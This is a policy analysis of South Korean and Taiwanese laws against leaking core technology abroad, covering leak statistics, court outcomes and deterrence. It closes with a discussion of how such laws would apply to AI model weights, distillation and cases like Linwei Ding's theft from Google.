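South Korea's published figures don't show that heavier penalties have reduced leaks abroad. Its intelligence service detected about 21 leaks a year from 2021 to 2025, slightly more than in the four years before. Courts send more people to prison than they did in 2021, but in 2025 they still suspended more than twice as many sentences as they enforced. Taiwan has had only one set of verdicts under its core technology provisions, which isn't enough to show a trend.

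### What the agencies count

South Korea's National Intelligence Service found 107 leaks of industrial technology abroad between 2021 and 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *Nearly 4 in 10 S. Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). Semiconductors accounted for 40 of them and displays for 21. Of the 107 leaks, 31 involved national core technologies, including nine in semiconductors.

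*기술유출 형사사건의 처리 실태와 개선 고려사항 논의*, by Hwang and Kwon of Korea University (2022), gives the service's yearly figures up to 2021. The last row of the table is the newer five-year totals minus the paper's 2021 figures.

| Year | Leaks abroad | Of which core technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 24 | 3 |
| 2018 | 20 | 5 |
| 2019 | 14 | 5 |
| 2020 | 17 | 9 |
| 2021 | 22 | 10 |
| 2022 to 2025, average per year | 21 | 5 |

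Core technology cases rose from 3 to 10 in four years, even though the three-year minimum sentence for leaking these technologies dates from 2019. Cases later fell to about five a year. These numbers are too small to show whether the legal protections deter people, and they also depend on which technologies are on the list and where the service looks. Hwang and Kwon inferred from the rise that the protections weren't deterring enough people, but by the same logic, the later fall would mean that the protections had started to work.

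The service counted 552 leaks from 2003 to 2023, according to Forney, or about 26 a year. The recent rate is below that long-run average.

The police separately count the cases they refer to prosecutors. Their overseas cases rose from 9 in 2021 to 27 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. The intelligence service found more than twice as many leaks as the police in 2021, but the police figure for 2025 is well above the service's recent average. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the police also count ordinary trade secrets. Of the 179 leaks they handled at home and abroad in 2025, only 22 fell under the Industrial Technology Protection Act and only eight involved core technologies, according to Financial News' *Police Crack Down on Technology Leaks Threatening National Security* (2026).

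Estimates of the damage are much less reliable than the counts. The news site Bizhankook puts the loss from leaks abroad between 2020 and June 2025 at 23.27 trillion won. Hwang and Kwon explain that an earlier official estimate, of about 22 trillion won, was the loss South Korea would have suffered if 99 detected attempts had succeeded. The newer figure may rest on the same assumption. 유 reports an estimated loss of tens of trillions of won from the CXMT leak alone, which would leave little or none of the 23.27 trillion won for all the other leaks.

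Taiwan's case counts are smaller. They fell from 26 in 2021 to seven in 2022 and three in 2023, but each figure comes from a different body that counted different things, so the fall may mean little. Under the core technology provisions, a court has convicted four engineers and one company, and one more prosecution is under way.

### More theft or better policing?

Recorded cases can rise because people leak more or because investigators find a larger share of the leaks. The police recorded nine cases of leaks abroad in 2021 and 33 in 2025. If they found a tenth of all leaks in both years, leaks rose from 90 to 330. If they found a tenth in 2021 but half in 2025, leaks fell from 90 to 66. Nobody knows the real share, because neither agency can count undiscovered leaks.

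There is good evidence that police effort drives at least part of the rise. Financial News reported that the police had recorded eight overseas cases by the end of June 2025. They began a 100-day crackdown in late July and finished the year with 33. (Financial News credits all 33 to the crackdown, but *국민 10명 중 9명 "핵심기술 해외유출 강력 대응해야"…처벌 강화·경제안보 법체계 마련 요구* (양, 2026) gives 33 as the total for the whole year.) The police therefore recorded about three times as many cases in the second half of the year as in the first, and engineers' willingness to leak technology is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months.

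The intellectual property ministry's own investigators also caught more suspects after they stepped up enforcement. The number rose 32 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Financial News' *Amid Stronger Crackdowns on Technology Leaks and Counterfeits* (2026), though that figure includes people who sold counterfeit goods.

Long delays before prosecution make the counts even harder to use as a test of the new penalties. CXMT allegedly obtained Samsung's recipe in 2016, and prosecutors were still charging people over it in 2025. The longer sentences introduced in July 2024 could not have deterred anyone involved. If they have deterred other engineers since then, the effect may not appear in the figures for several years.

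### What happens to people who get caught

*기술유출범죄 5년새 최대…실형 27명 ‘솜방망이’* (최, 2026) reports the best recent figures on prosecutions and trials, which came from the justice ministry through a lawmaker's office. They cover all technology leaks, including those between Korean companies.

| People | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases handled by prosecutors | 1,043 | 890 | 858 | 966 | 1,189 | 449 |
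| Indicted | 110 | 83 | 108 | 176 | 203 | 69 |
| Cleared by prosecutors | 206 | 186 | 218 | 232 | 255 | Not given |
| Sent to prison at first trial | 15 | 10 | 31 | 33 | 27 | 15 |
| Prison terms as a share of first-trial defendants | 10% | 11% | 28% | 24% | 19% | 25% |

The largest jump in prison sentences came in 2023, the year before the new sentencing guidelines. The share of defendants sent to prison rose from about 16 percent for 2021 to 2023 combined to about 21 percent from January 2025 to June 2026, but the later share is lower than in 2023 alone. Whether the guidelines seem to have helped therefore depends on the baseline. They were also meant to make prison terms longer, which these figures don't measure.

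Trial sentences alone are an incomplete record of punishment, because appeal courts can be harsher. Asia Economy's *Researchers Who Leaked Semiconductor Technology to China After Missing Promotion* reported that in June 2026 the Daejeon High Court imprisoned accomplices in the wafer-polishing case after the trial court had given them probation. Other appeals ended more leniently, including two in the CXMT case.

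Before 2024, South Korean courts acquitted an unusually large share of defendants in technology cases. Hwang and Kwon studied 835 first-instance cases under the trade secret and industrial technology laws. Park's *Industrial Technology Crime Acquittal Rate at 35%* describes a study of 81 cases under the Industrial Technology Protection Act alone, which Kim Min-bae, a law professor at Inha University, conducted for a business federation. Asia Economy's *Most Technology Leaks Result in Suspended Sentences* reports figures the trade ministry gave in 2023.

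| Source | Acquitted | Suspended sentence | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and Kwon, 2015 to 2020 | 22.9% | 36.0% | 9.9% |
| Kim Min-bae, 2017 to 2021 | 34.6% | 39.5% | 6.2% |
| Trade ministry, announced in 2023 | 30.3% | 54.5% | Not given |

The acquittal rate for all crimes over the same years was between 3 and 4 percent. The figures 최 obtained don't include acquittals, so they can't show whether the rate has dropped since the law changed.

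The ministry blamed the acquittals on the requirement to prove an improper purpose. It described a vicious circle in which few convictions gave the sentencing commission little reason to raise its guidelines. One of Hwang and Kwon's examples supports the ministry's explanation for the acquittals. An engineer at an equipment supplier copied part of a customer's core technology onto a USB drive and passed it to colleagues at the supplier's headquarters in Israel. The court acquitted him because he wanted to improve the equipment, which would also have helped the customer. He would find it much harder to escape conviction under the present wording of South Korea's law. The facts resemble those of the TSMC and Tokyo Electron case, in which a Taiwanese court sent four engineers to prison.

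But purpose was a minor problem in trade secret cases. The patent office recorded 341 grounds for acquittal in such cases from 2017 to 2019, and only 16 concerned an improper purpose. About half (169) were findings that the company had not managed the information as a secret, a problem that longer sentences do not fix. Hwang and Kwon say the problem mostly affects smaller companies without proper security systems, and police figures for 2025 show that small and medium-sized companies were the victims in 87 percent of all leaks.

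South Korea's Supreme Court may have made trade secret cases easier for prosecutors to win. In a case about semiconductor sales material leaked to a Chinese competitor, it held that information can be a trade secret even if most employees can see it on the internal network, according to Busan Ilbo's *반도체 영업자료 중국 경쟁사에 유출… 대법원, 일부 무죄도 유죄로 판단* (2026).

The remaining difficulties are mostly practical. Hwang and Kwon write that a single judge usually hears trade secret cases, often with no experience of them. Trial prosecutors change every six to twelve months. The company understands the technology best but has limited rights to take part, so a defendant with specialist lawyers can overwhelm a prosecutor with old patents and claim that the secret was already public.

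### An illustration: weighing an offer

The numbers in this example are invented. A chip maker in China offers a Korean engineer who can bring a process recipe 300 million won a year more than he earns now for four years, or 1.2 billion won extra in total. He thinks he has a 20 percent chance of getting caught and, if caught, a 50 percent chance of going to prison for three years. His overall chance of prison is therefore 10 percent, and his expected prison time is 10 percent of three years, or a little under four months.

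To compare this with the salary, suppose he considers a year in prison as bad as losing 300 million won, so three years would be as bad as losing 900 million won. The court would also confiscate his extra pay, which brings the total loss to 2.1 billion won. A 10 percent chance of losing 2.1 billion won is an expected loss of 210 million won, and the offer is worth almost six times as much.

| What changes | Chance of prison | Sentence | Expected cost |
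|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 3 years | 210 million won |
| The sentence doubles | 10% | 6 years | 300 million won |
| The chance of getting caught doubles | 20% | 3 years | 420 million won |
| Both chances rise to 80% | 64% | 3 years | 1,344 million won |

The expected cost exceeds the 1.2 billion won he would gain only in the last row. With a 10 percent chance of prison, the sentence would have to be 36 years to have the same effect, twice the maximum in the 2024 guidelines for a core technology leak.

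The chance of conviction matters most because a higher chance raises the expected loss of everything the engineer has at stake, including his pay and, in real life, his career. A longer sentence adds only to the expected loss from prison. The difference between the two shrinks if he dreads prison more. If he considers each year in prison as bad as losing 3 billion won, doubling the sentence raises the expected cost to 1.92 billion won, and doubling the chance of getting caught raises it to 2.04 billion. Either would make him refuse. So longer sentences can deter some people, particularly those who already think they might get caught.

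Real engineers have reasons to discount the threat further. In the CXMT case, a court handed down the first sentence more than eight years after the leak, and the man who allegedly copied the recipe is still in China. Some sentences are also much shorter than three years. The former SK hynix employee who put secrets in his résumé got 18 months, according to Asia Economy's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*.

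Hwang and Kwon reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that South Korea's maximum penalties are already comparable to those of other major countries, and that raising them will have its full effect only when punishment becomes more certain. But they explain acquittals and don't measure whether anyone decided against leaking. Criminologists who study other crimes have generally found that the risk of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Engineers may respond to long sentences more than most offenders do, since they have time to think and a lot to lose, but nobody seems to have tested this.

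### Who reports a leak

Detection often depends on tips. The investigation into cleaning equipment from Semes, a Samsung subsidiary, began with information from the intelligence service, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*. The police have also asked companies and the public to come forward.

People inside a Chinese competitor are best placed to notice stolen technology, but they take a serious risk by reporting it. One Korean engineer who told South Korea's intelligence service about a suspected leak of chip technology has been detained in China for nearly three years under its counter-espionage law, and the service failed to negotiate his release, according to Insight's *국정원에 반도체 유출 알린 한국 기술자, 중국서 반간첩법으로 3년째 구금* (2026). Others who know about a leak may well keep quiet, which would lower the chance that thieves are caught,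 however long the prison sentences are.

### What was left to save

In most of the main cases, the technology had already reached the people who wanted it.

| Case | Where the technology was when the authorities acted |
|---|---|
| CXMT and Samsung's DRAM recipe | At CXMT. Prosecutors date the leak to 2016 and filed their first charges in 2024 |
| Eugene Technology's drawings | With the group, which had already built equipment from them |
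| SK hynix résumé | Partly at a Chinese company, though SK hynix recovered most of what the employee took |
| TSMC and Tokyo Electron | At the supplier's Taiwanese unit, though Tokyo Electron found no sign that it had gone further |
| TSMC manager's planned company in China | Back with TSMC, which recovered all the copies, according to prosecutors |

In the one case where prosecutors say nothing leaked, TSMC noticed the problem itself. In the Tokyo Electron case, TSMC's report to the authorities probably limited the damage, because Chen Li-ming had already moved on to the next generation of chips. An arrest can't take back a process that a competitor has already learned, but it can stop the same people from handing over the next one.

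CXMT is the most expensive example of acting too late. Its share of DRAM revenue reached 10 percent for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까* (박, 2026). It has also listed its shares in Shanghai, which gives it money for further development. People in the industry estimate that South Korea leads China by around three years in some areas of DRAM and high-bandwidth memory, according to 박.

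The leak is only one cause of this growth. 권 points out that a plant with the right machines and settings may still produce too few working chips, because only people with mass-production experience know which step to adjust when something goes wrong. Without Samsung's recipe, CXMT might have reached the same point a few years later, and a few years can be worth a great deal in memory chips.

In this case, the earlier law failed to stop a leak of one of the country's most valuable processes. Today's penalties came later, so the case is weak evidence of how well they deter leaks.

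### Better arguments than the leak count

Court outcomes are better evidence for these laws than the number of leaks. South Korea's first-instance courts now send about 30 people a year to prison, up from 15 or fewer a year in 2021 and 2022. In Taiwan, TSMC reported its own engineers, and two of them received final sentences within 13 months, which gives other companies a reason to report leaks too.

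The laws may also make recruitment more expensive. CXMT paid its recruits far more than Samsung had and tried to hide some of them. Some of that pay was for scarce skills, but part of it probably compensated them for legal risk. A law that makes stealing a manufacturing process slower and more expensive is useful even if it doesn't prevent the theft.

A few police figures are also consistent with deterrence. Overseas leaks of chip technology fell from nine in 2024 to five in 2025, and China's share of all overseas cases fell from 74 to 55 percent. But one year of such small numbers is weak evidence, and recruiters may just have become harder for police to find.

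In June 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, surveyed 1,000 adults, and 90.7 percent favoured heavier punishment for leaking core technology abroad, 양 reports. This support helps a government keep the laws in place, but the respondents had no special knowledge of whether longer sentences work.

The case against the laws is that they punish the wrong people, and too late. Forney writes that the stolen technology is often no longer cutting-edge by the time a trial ends, and that the people who organise the theft stay out of reach. The engineers who go to prison are easier to replace than the technology they took. The laws also subject all engineers, the great majority of whom never steal anything, to broader offences and closer monitoring.

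Leaks have also continued. 서울신문's *“中으로” 5년간 반도체 기술 40건 해외로 샜다…핵심 기술도 뚫려* (2026) reports that there are still around 20 a year despite tougher penalties. On 2 December 2026 a court considered whether to detain the managing partner of a large law firm over another suspected leak from Semes, according to a column by 박, *로펌 대표까지 반도체 기술유출 의혹이라니*. He denies the accusation. If it is true, the penalties failed to deter someone who presumably knew them well.

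On balance, the record supports spending more on finding leaks early and winning cases, but gives little support for raising maximum sentences again. In October 2026 the South Korean government announced that it would give the trade ministry its own investigators and toughen penalties to take account of what the victim had spent developing the technology (Electronic Times, *칼 빼든 정부, 산업부에 특사경 도입*, 2026). The investigators seem more promising than the tougher penalties, provided they understand chip processes well enough to recognise a stolen one.

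## How far the two models fit AI developers

Neither South Korea's list nor Taiwan's appears to cover AI model weights, so someone who stole them would mostly face ordinary trade secret charges in both places. Either government could add weights to its list. That would help most against an insider who takes files to another country. US law already punishes this but sets no minimum sentence. Listing weights would do little about researchers who move between domestic competitors, and it might mean that selling model access to foreign customers counts as an export.

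### What the lists say about AI

South Korea's list of national core technologies does not appear to include language models or training methods. It does cover some products that may use AI, such as autonomous ships, and it protects the memory that AI processors need as memory technology. The term "AI" appeared in an entry about coating steel, "AI-based ultra-precise plating control technology", until July 2024. The ministry then dropped "AI-based" and added the plating equipment, according to asialaw's comparison of the old and new wording.

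Shin & Kim's summary shows that AI is not a field on the shorter list of national advanced strategic technologies either. The science ministry's similarly named list of 12 "national strategic technologies" does include AI, according to Financial News' *Ministry of Science and ICT to Refine '12 National Strategic Technologies'* (2025). But that list guides government support and doesn't bring the penalties for leaks. South Korean tax law also treats AI as a national strategic technology, and a draft rule from the finance ministry would extend the tax treatment to data centres that mainly provide AI services.

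Taiwan's first list, from December 2023, covered five industries, none of them AI, the Taipei Times reported. The entry closest to AI since then, from December 2024, covers the design of high-performance chips for AI computing. The draft of November 2026 extends to AI, according to press reports, so the final list may include it.

For now, AI developers in South Korea and Taiwan must rely mainly on ordinary trade secret law. In South Korea, stealing model weights for a foreign state might also count as espionage if a court accepted that the weights were a state secret.

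According to Shin & Kim, a Korean company can also ask the trade ministry to certify that it holds an "advanced technology", which then counts as industrial technology under the Industrial Technology Protection Act. Leaking the technology abroad is a crime under that act, but the company needs no permission to export it and doesn't have to set up protected zones. The company also becomes eligible for tax reductions, cash grants and E-7 visas for foreign employees. If the ministry's notice covers its technology, an AI company might prefer certification to being on the core list.

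Some developers release their weights for anyone to download. Trade secret law can't protect the weights after that, though the training code, the data and the record of failed experiments can stay secret. The South Korean government planned to release the weights of its state-backed models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*. The government gives the development teams processors and helps pay for their data, as Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) describes.

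If the trade ministry listed AI models as core technology, this support might count as public research funding, and the teams would then need approval for every export. Publishing weights online is hard to distinguish from exporting them to every country, so the government would be funding models for public release while restricting their export.

### When an AI agent opens the file

AI services also create a problem for companies whose technology is already listed. Suppose an engineer at a Korean battery maker connects an AI agent to the server holding the company's cathode recipes and asks it why a batch failed. The agent searches the server, sends the relevant passages to a model running in another country and returns a summary.

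According to Shin & Kim, the trade ministry's guidelines treat a company as exporting core technology if it lets a foreign company access, view or use that technology in a cloud service. Whether a foreign AI provider has gained access may depend on its contract and settings, such as whether its staff can read what customers send and how long it keeps copies. Encrypted storage looks safer if only the Korean company holds the key, because the foreign provider can't read the files.

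The agent could also pass the recipe to someone else. If an employee of the company's Chinese subsidiary can use the same agent, it may quote passages from files that he could not open himself. This would more clearly be an export, because the rules treat the subsidiary as a foreign company. Exporting without a required report has been a crime since July 2025, but perhaps nobody at the battery maker decided to send him anything.

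Yulchon's *Beyond Cloud Storage* (2026), a newsletter from a Korean law firm, argues that companies have worried mostly about what employees type into chatbots. It advises them to check what an AI agent may open, who may operate it, and where the files and answers end up. An AI provider that wants Korean chip and battery makers as customers will have to answer these questions.

These rules protect listed information but don't cover the use of powerful computers. The Korea Economic Institute's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* points out that a foreign engineer can gain strategic AI capabilities by renting processors remotely, without receiving a chip or a document. It argues that neither US nor South Korean export law explicitly covers this.

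### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft from an AI company concerned the machines that train models rather than the models themselves. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. His indictment alleges that he pasted text into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, and that this helped him avoid immediate detection.

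While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own, Zhisuan. The US Department of Justice said he pitched investors an AI supercomputer that would be a modified copy of Google's. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google. Google detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

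Prosecutors charged him in March 2024. By February 2025 he faced 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that the prosecution was turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026).

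A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, but on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

On this point, prosecutors had cited Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China catch up in computing infrastructure. The US Department of Justice also said he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The judge was unconvinced, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

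On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Other thieves have received much longer terms under the same law. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on missile detection, received 46 months after pleading guilty to one count, according to the US Department of Justice.

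Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor that runs programmes for entrepreneurs. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

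The State Department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the department had first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen secrets and two companies. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail to reach people who profit from a theft overseas. Sanctions can at least cut them off from American money, though this would hurt a start-up looking for foreign investors much more than a company like CXMT, which can raise money in Shanghai. South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act and Article 3 of Taiwan's National Security Act contain no similar sanctions.

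### The same theft under three countries' laws

Prosecutors charged Ding under the Economic Espionage Act, which the US Congress passed in 1996. The act has one offence for thefts that benefit a foreign government and another for thefts that benefit anyone other than the owner.

| Offence | Does it need an official list? | Must the files be a trade secret? | What foreign link must prosecutors prove? | Prison |
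|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economic espionage | No | Yes | The thief intended or knew that a foreign government, or a body it controls, would benefit | Up to 15 years |
| US theft of trade secrets | No | Yes | None | Up to 10 years |
| South Korea, leak of core technology | Yes | No | The person knew of the use abroad | At least 3 years |
| Taiwan, extraterritorial use | Yes | Yes | The person intended use abroad | 3 to 10 years |

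The espionage charges against Ding failed because the evidence pointed to companies in China rather than to the state. Taiwan's extraterritorial use offence would avoid that problem because prosecutors would only have to show that he meant to use the files outside the country. His pitches to investors about a company in China would be strong evidence of this. Arguing that he never used the files would not help him much, since the offence is complete once someone copies them with that intention.

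His lawyers could still have argued in Taiwan that the documents weren't trade secrets. In South Korea, they would have had to argue about whether an entry on the list covered the documents. A clear entry might have shortened that part of the trial.

Under either law, the minimum sentence would have been about three times what Ding received, unless the judge found grounds to go below it. It isn't clear that a longer sentence would have been better. Three years may be right for an engineer who hands a competitor a working design, but Ding seems to have produced little more than investor presentations. If American prosecutors lack anything, it is an offence between ordinary theft and espionage that punishes taking valuable technology abroad without requiring proof that a state was involved. Congress could create that offence without drawing up a list of protected technologies.

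### A researcher leaves for a competitor

Developers also lose knowledge when staff leave for another company in the same country. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to his own devices. A federal judge in California temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

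xAI then sued OpenAI too, accusing it of poaching staff to get its secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to file a revised one, because xAI had not alleged enough misconduct by OpenAI itself. A new employer isn't liable just because a recruit arrives with stolen files.

Core technology law would add little to a dispute like this. Taiwan's two offences would not apply, because both companies are American and the files would have stayed in the United States. South Korea's basic offence covers domestic leaks of industrial technology, but the three-year minimum sentence applies only to leaks abroad. If Li had been leaving for a developer in Beijing, a case over the same files would have been far more serious under both laws.

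South Korea's Strategic Industries Act also lets companies offer designated specialists a contract that bars them from competing jobs abroad. California, where many leading AI developers are based, doesn't enforce most such agreements. A judge in a federal trade secret case also can't stop people from taking a job merely because of what they know. Congress would have to override both rules to copy the Korean contract. Californian companies have built the leading AI models without such contracts, and California's rule also helps them when they hire.

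### Suppliers and intruders

An AI developer shares its secrets with other companies. Cloud providers run its models, contractors prepare its training data, and outside testers see systems before release. If an employee of one of these companies steals a secret, the Economic Espionage Act covers the thief and anyone who knowingly receives it. A company can be fined up to the greater of $5 million or three times the secret's value, but prosecutors generally have to show that its employee acted for the company's benefit.

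Taiwan's rule is stricter on the supplier, which has to show that it did everything possible to prevent the offence. Since Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit was fined, suppliers have good reason to ask where a helpful new document came from. An American version of the rule could make data contractors and cloud providers supervise their staff more closely, but small contractors might struggle to prove they had done everything possible.

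South Korea would also regulate what the developer may share. A foreign cloud provider or testing firm with access to listed technology could count as the recipient of an export. A developer that runs its models in data centres in several countries could therefore have to file a report or an application for each new arrangement.

Hackers are harder to reach with either law. US law already makes it a crime to break into a computer, and a longer prison sentence would do little to deter an attacker who works for a foreign intelligence service and never travels. The Korean duty to report leaks would make more of a difference. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the police or the public, and the incident became public when the New York Times reported it more than a year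 later.

A South Korean company that holds core technology must tell the ministry and an intelligence agency immediately if that technology is stolen. An agency that hears from one AI developer can warn the others, who probably face the same attackers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so the warning comes late. Developers could be required to report thefts without a list of protected technologies, but the penalty for not reporting would have to be larger than South Korea's 10 million won.

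### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation uses a model's outputs and doesn't require taking the developer's files. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could generate in a few weeks. The evidence came from Anthropic's own records. According to The Next Web, the White House has since accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

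This is hard to treat as theft of a secret, because the developer sends every answer to a customer. Trade secret law also generally lets people study a product they obtained lawfully, though using false identities could weaken that defence. In 2020 a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect a very large number of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Nobody has established that the same reasoning applies to a model's answers.

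A Taiwanese prosecutor would face the same difficulty, because the stolen information must both be a trade secret and belong to a listed technology. Korean law doesn't require secrecy in the same way, but a prosecutor would have to argue that a collection of answers is the listed technology and that the customer got it improperly.

Listing could also cause trouble for the developer it is meant to protect. The Korean guidelines treat letting a foreign company use core technology through the cloud as an export, so a listed model might need clearance before foreign customers could use it. Just Security discusses the related problem of who is responsible for an export under US law when a model gives a foreign user controlled technical information. Such a conversation leaves little evidence that an outsider could find. The developer has its own logs, so its checks on new accounts and unusual use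 will probably stop more distillation than a core technology law would.

### Where models differ from chips

A thief can copy a model's weights in full. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to upload at one gigabit per second. CXMT began mass production about seven years after it allegedly obtained Samsung's recipe, but somebody with stolen weights and enough processors could have the model running within days. An arrest several months later would recover very little.

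This makes prevention more important than punishment, but it gives developers a defence that chip makers lack. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers or photograph them from a screen. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same upload takes about three months. Anthropic announced controls on outgoing traffic in May 2025. A government that listed weights as a protected technology could require such controls. South Korea's current duties, such as protected zones and confidentiality agreements, are better suited to factories.

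Training methods are harder to list because they change quickly. Even a list of chip technologies can omit a valuable method, as in the SK hynix case. An entry naming a particular training technique could be out of date before the committee approves it. A vaguer entry, such as "methods for training advanced AI", would last longer but give a researcher almost no guidance on what she may discuss.

Weights are easier to define. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of weights from closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. It dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to start complying. A threshold like this lets a developer check whether the rule applies, but it misses a smaller model that matches a larger one because of better training or distillation. It also keeps covering models that are no longer advanced. A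 simple fix would be to exclude older models, as South Korea's entry for self-driving car parts does for technology that has been on the market for three years or more.

The rules on staff fit AI developers worst. AI research in the United States depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had leading papers at a major AI conference in 2022. Of those working at US institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Many AI researchers also expect to publish and give talks, while process engineers at chip companies usually expect to keep their work confidential.

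US export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, unless the person has permanent residence or similar protection. If the government put export controls on model weights or training methods, a developer might need licences to share them with some of its own researchers. Taiwan's travel rule would affect fewer people, since it applies only to projects with majority government funding, and most leading American developers pay for their own research.

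### Proposals to list frontier AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for government control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI companies could not protect themselves from foreign intelligence services on their own, and that the government would have to become deeply involved. He also thought research insights mattered more than model weights at the time, and that stealing those insights could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger.

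If he is right about insights, a list that protects model weights would protect the less valuable secret. But insights are the hardest thing to describe in a list, and a researcher can pass one on in conversation. His argument therefore supports tighter internal secrecy, with fewer people knowing each result, more than it supports a Korean-style list entry.

In June 2026, the US government went further and imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, as OECD's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) records. The order limited Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, to US citizens, according to Why Times, a Korean news site. Officials feared that entities linked to China could distil Mythos. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide, and even its own foreign employees lost access.

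Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public, so the cut-off did not last. It still shows how disruptive a control on using a model can be when the developer sells access to the public. A rule limited to the weights would not have affected customers, though it would not have stopped distillation.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, put more emphasis on the companies' own security. It described 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of protection, and concluded that resisting the most capable states would need help from the national security agencies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for the government to work with developers against hackers and insider threats, and the promise to share intelligence on distillation follows the same approach.

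This approach suits weights well because it aims to prevent copying and doesn't depend on catching the thief. But security slows research, so a company racing its competitors may decide against the highest level. South Korea's law at least makes some precautions compulsory. A government could require AI developers to meet a security standard, and pay part of the cost, without making it a separate crime to leak a listed technology.

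Others worry more about losing researchers than about losing files. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent for a study published in 2023. The Justice Department had recently ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. Sixty-one percent of those surveyed had thought about leaving the United States. Xie and his colleagues warned that the country could lose talent to China and elsewhere.

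Far fewer researchers leave than consider leaving, and AI companies pay far more than universities, so the figure probably overstates the risk for them. But losing even a few of the best researchers could do more harm than a prevented theft would have, since they would legally take their knowledge with them. That is a good reason to place controls on the servers that hold the weights, where they burden everyone equally, and to be much more careful with rules that depend on a researcher's nationality.
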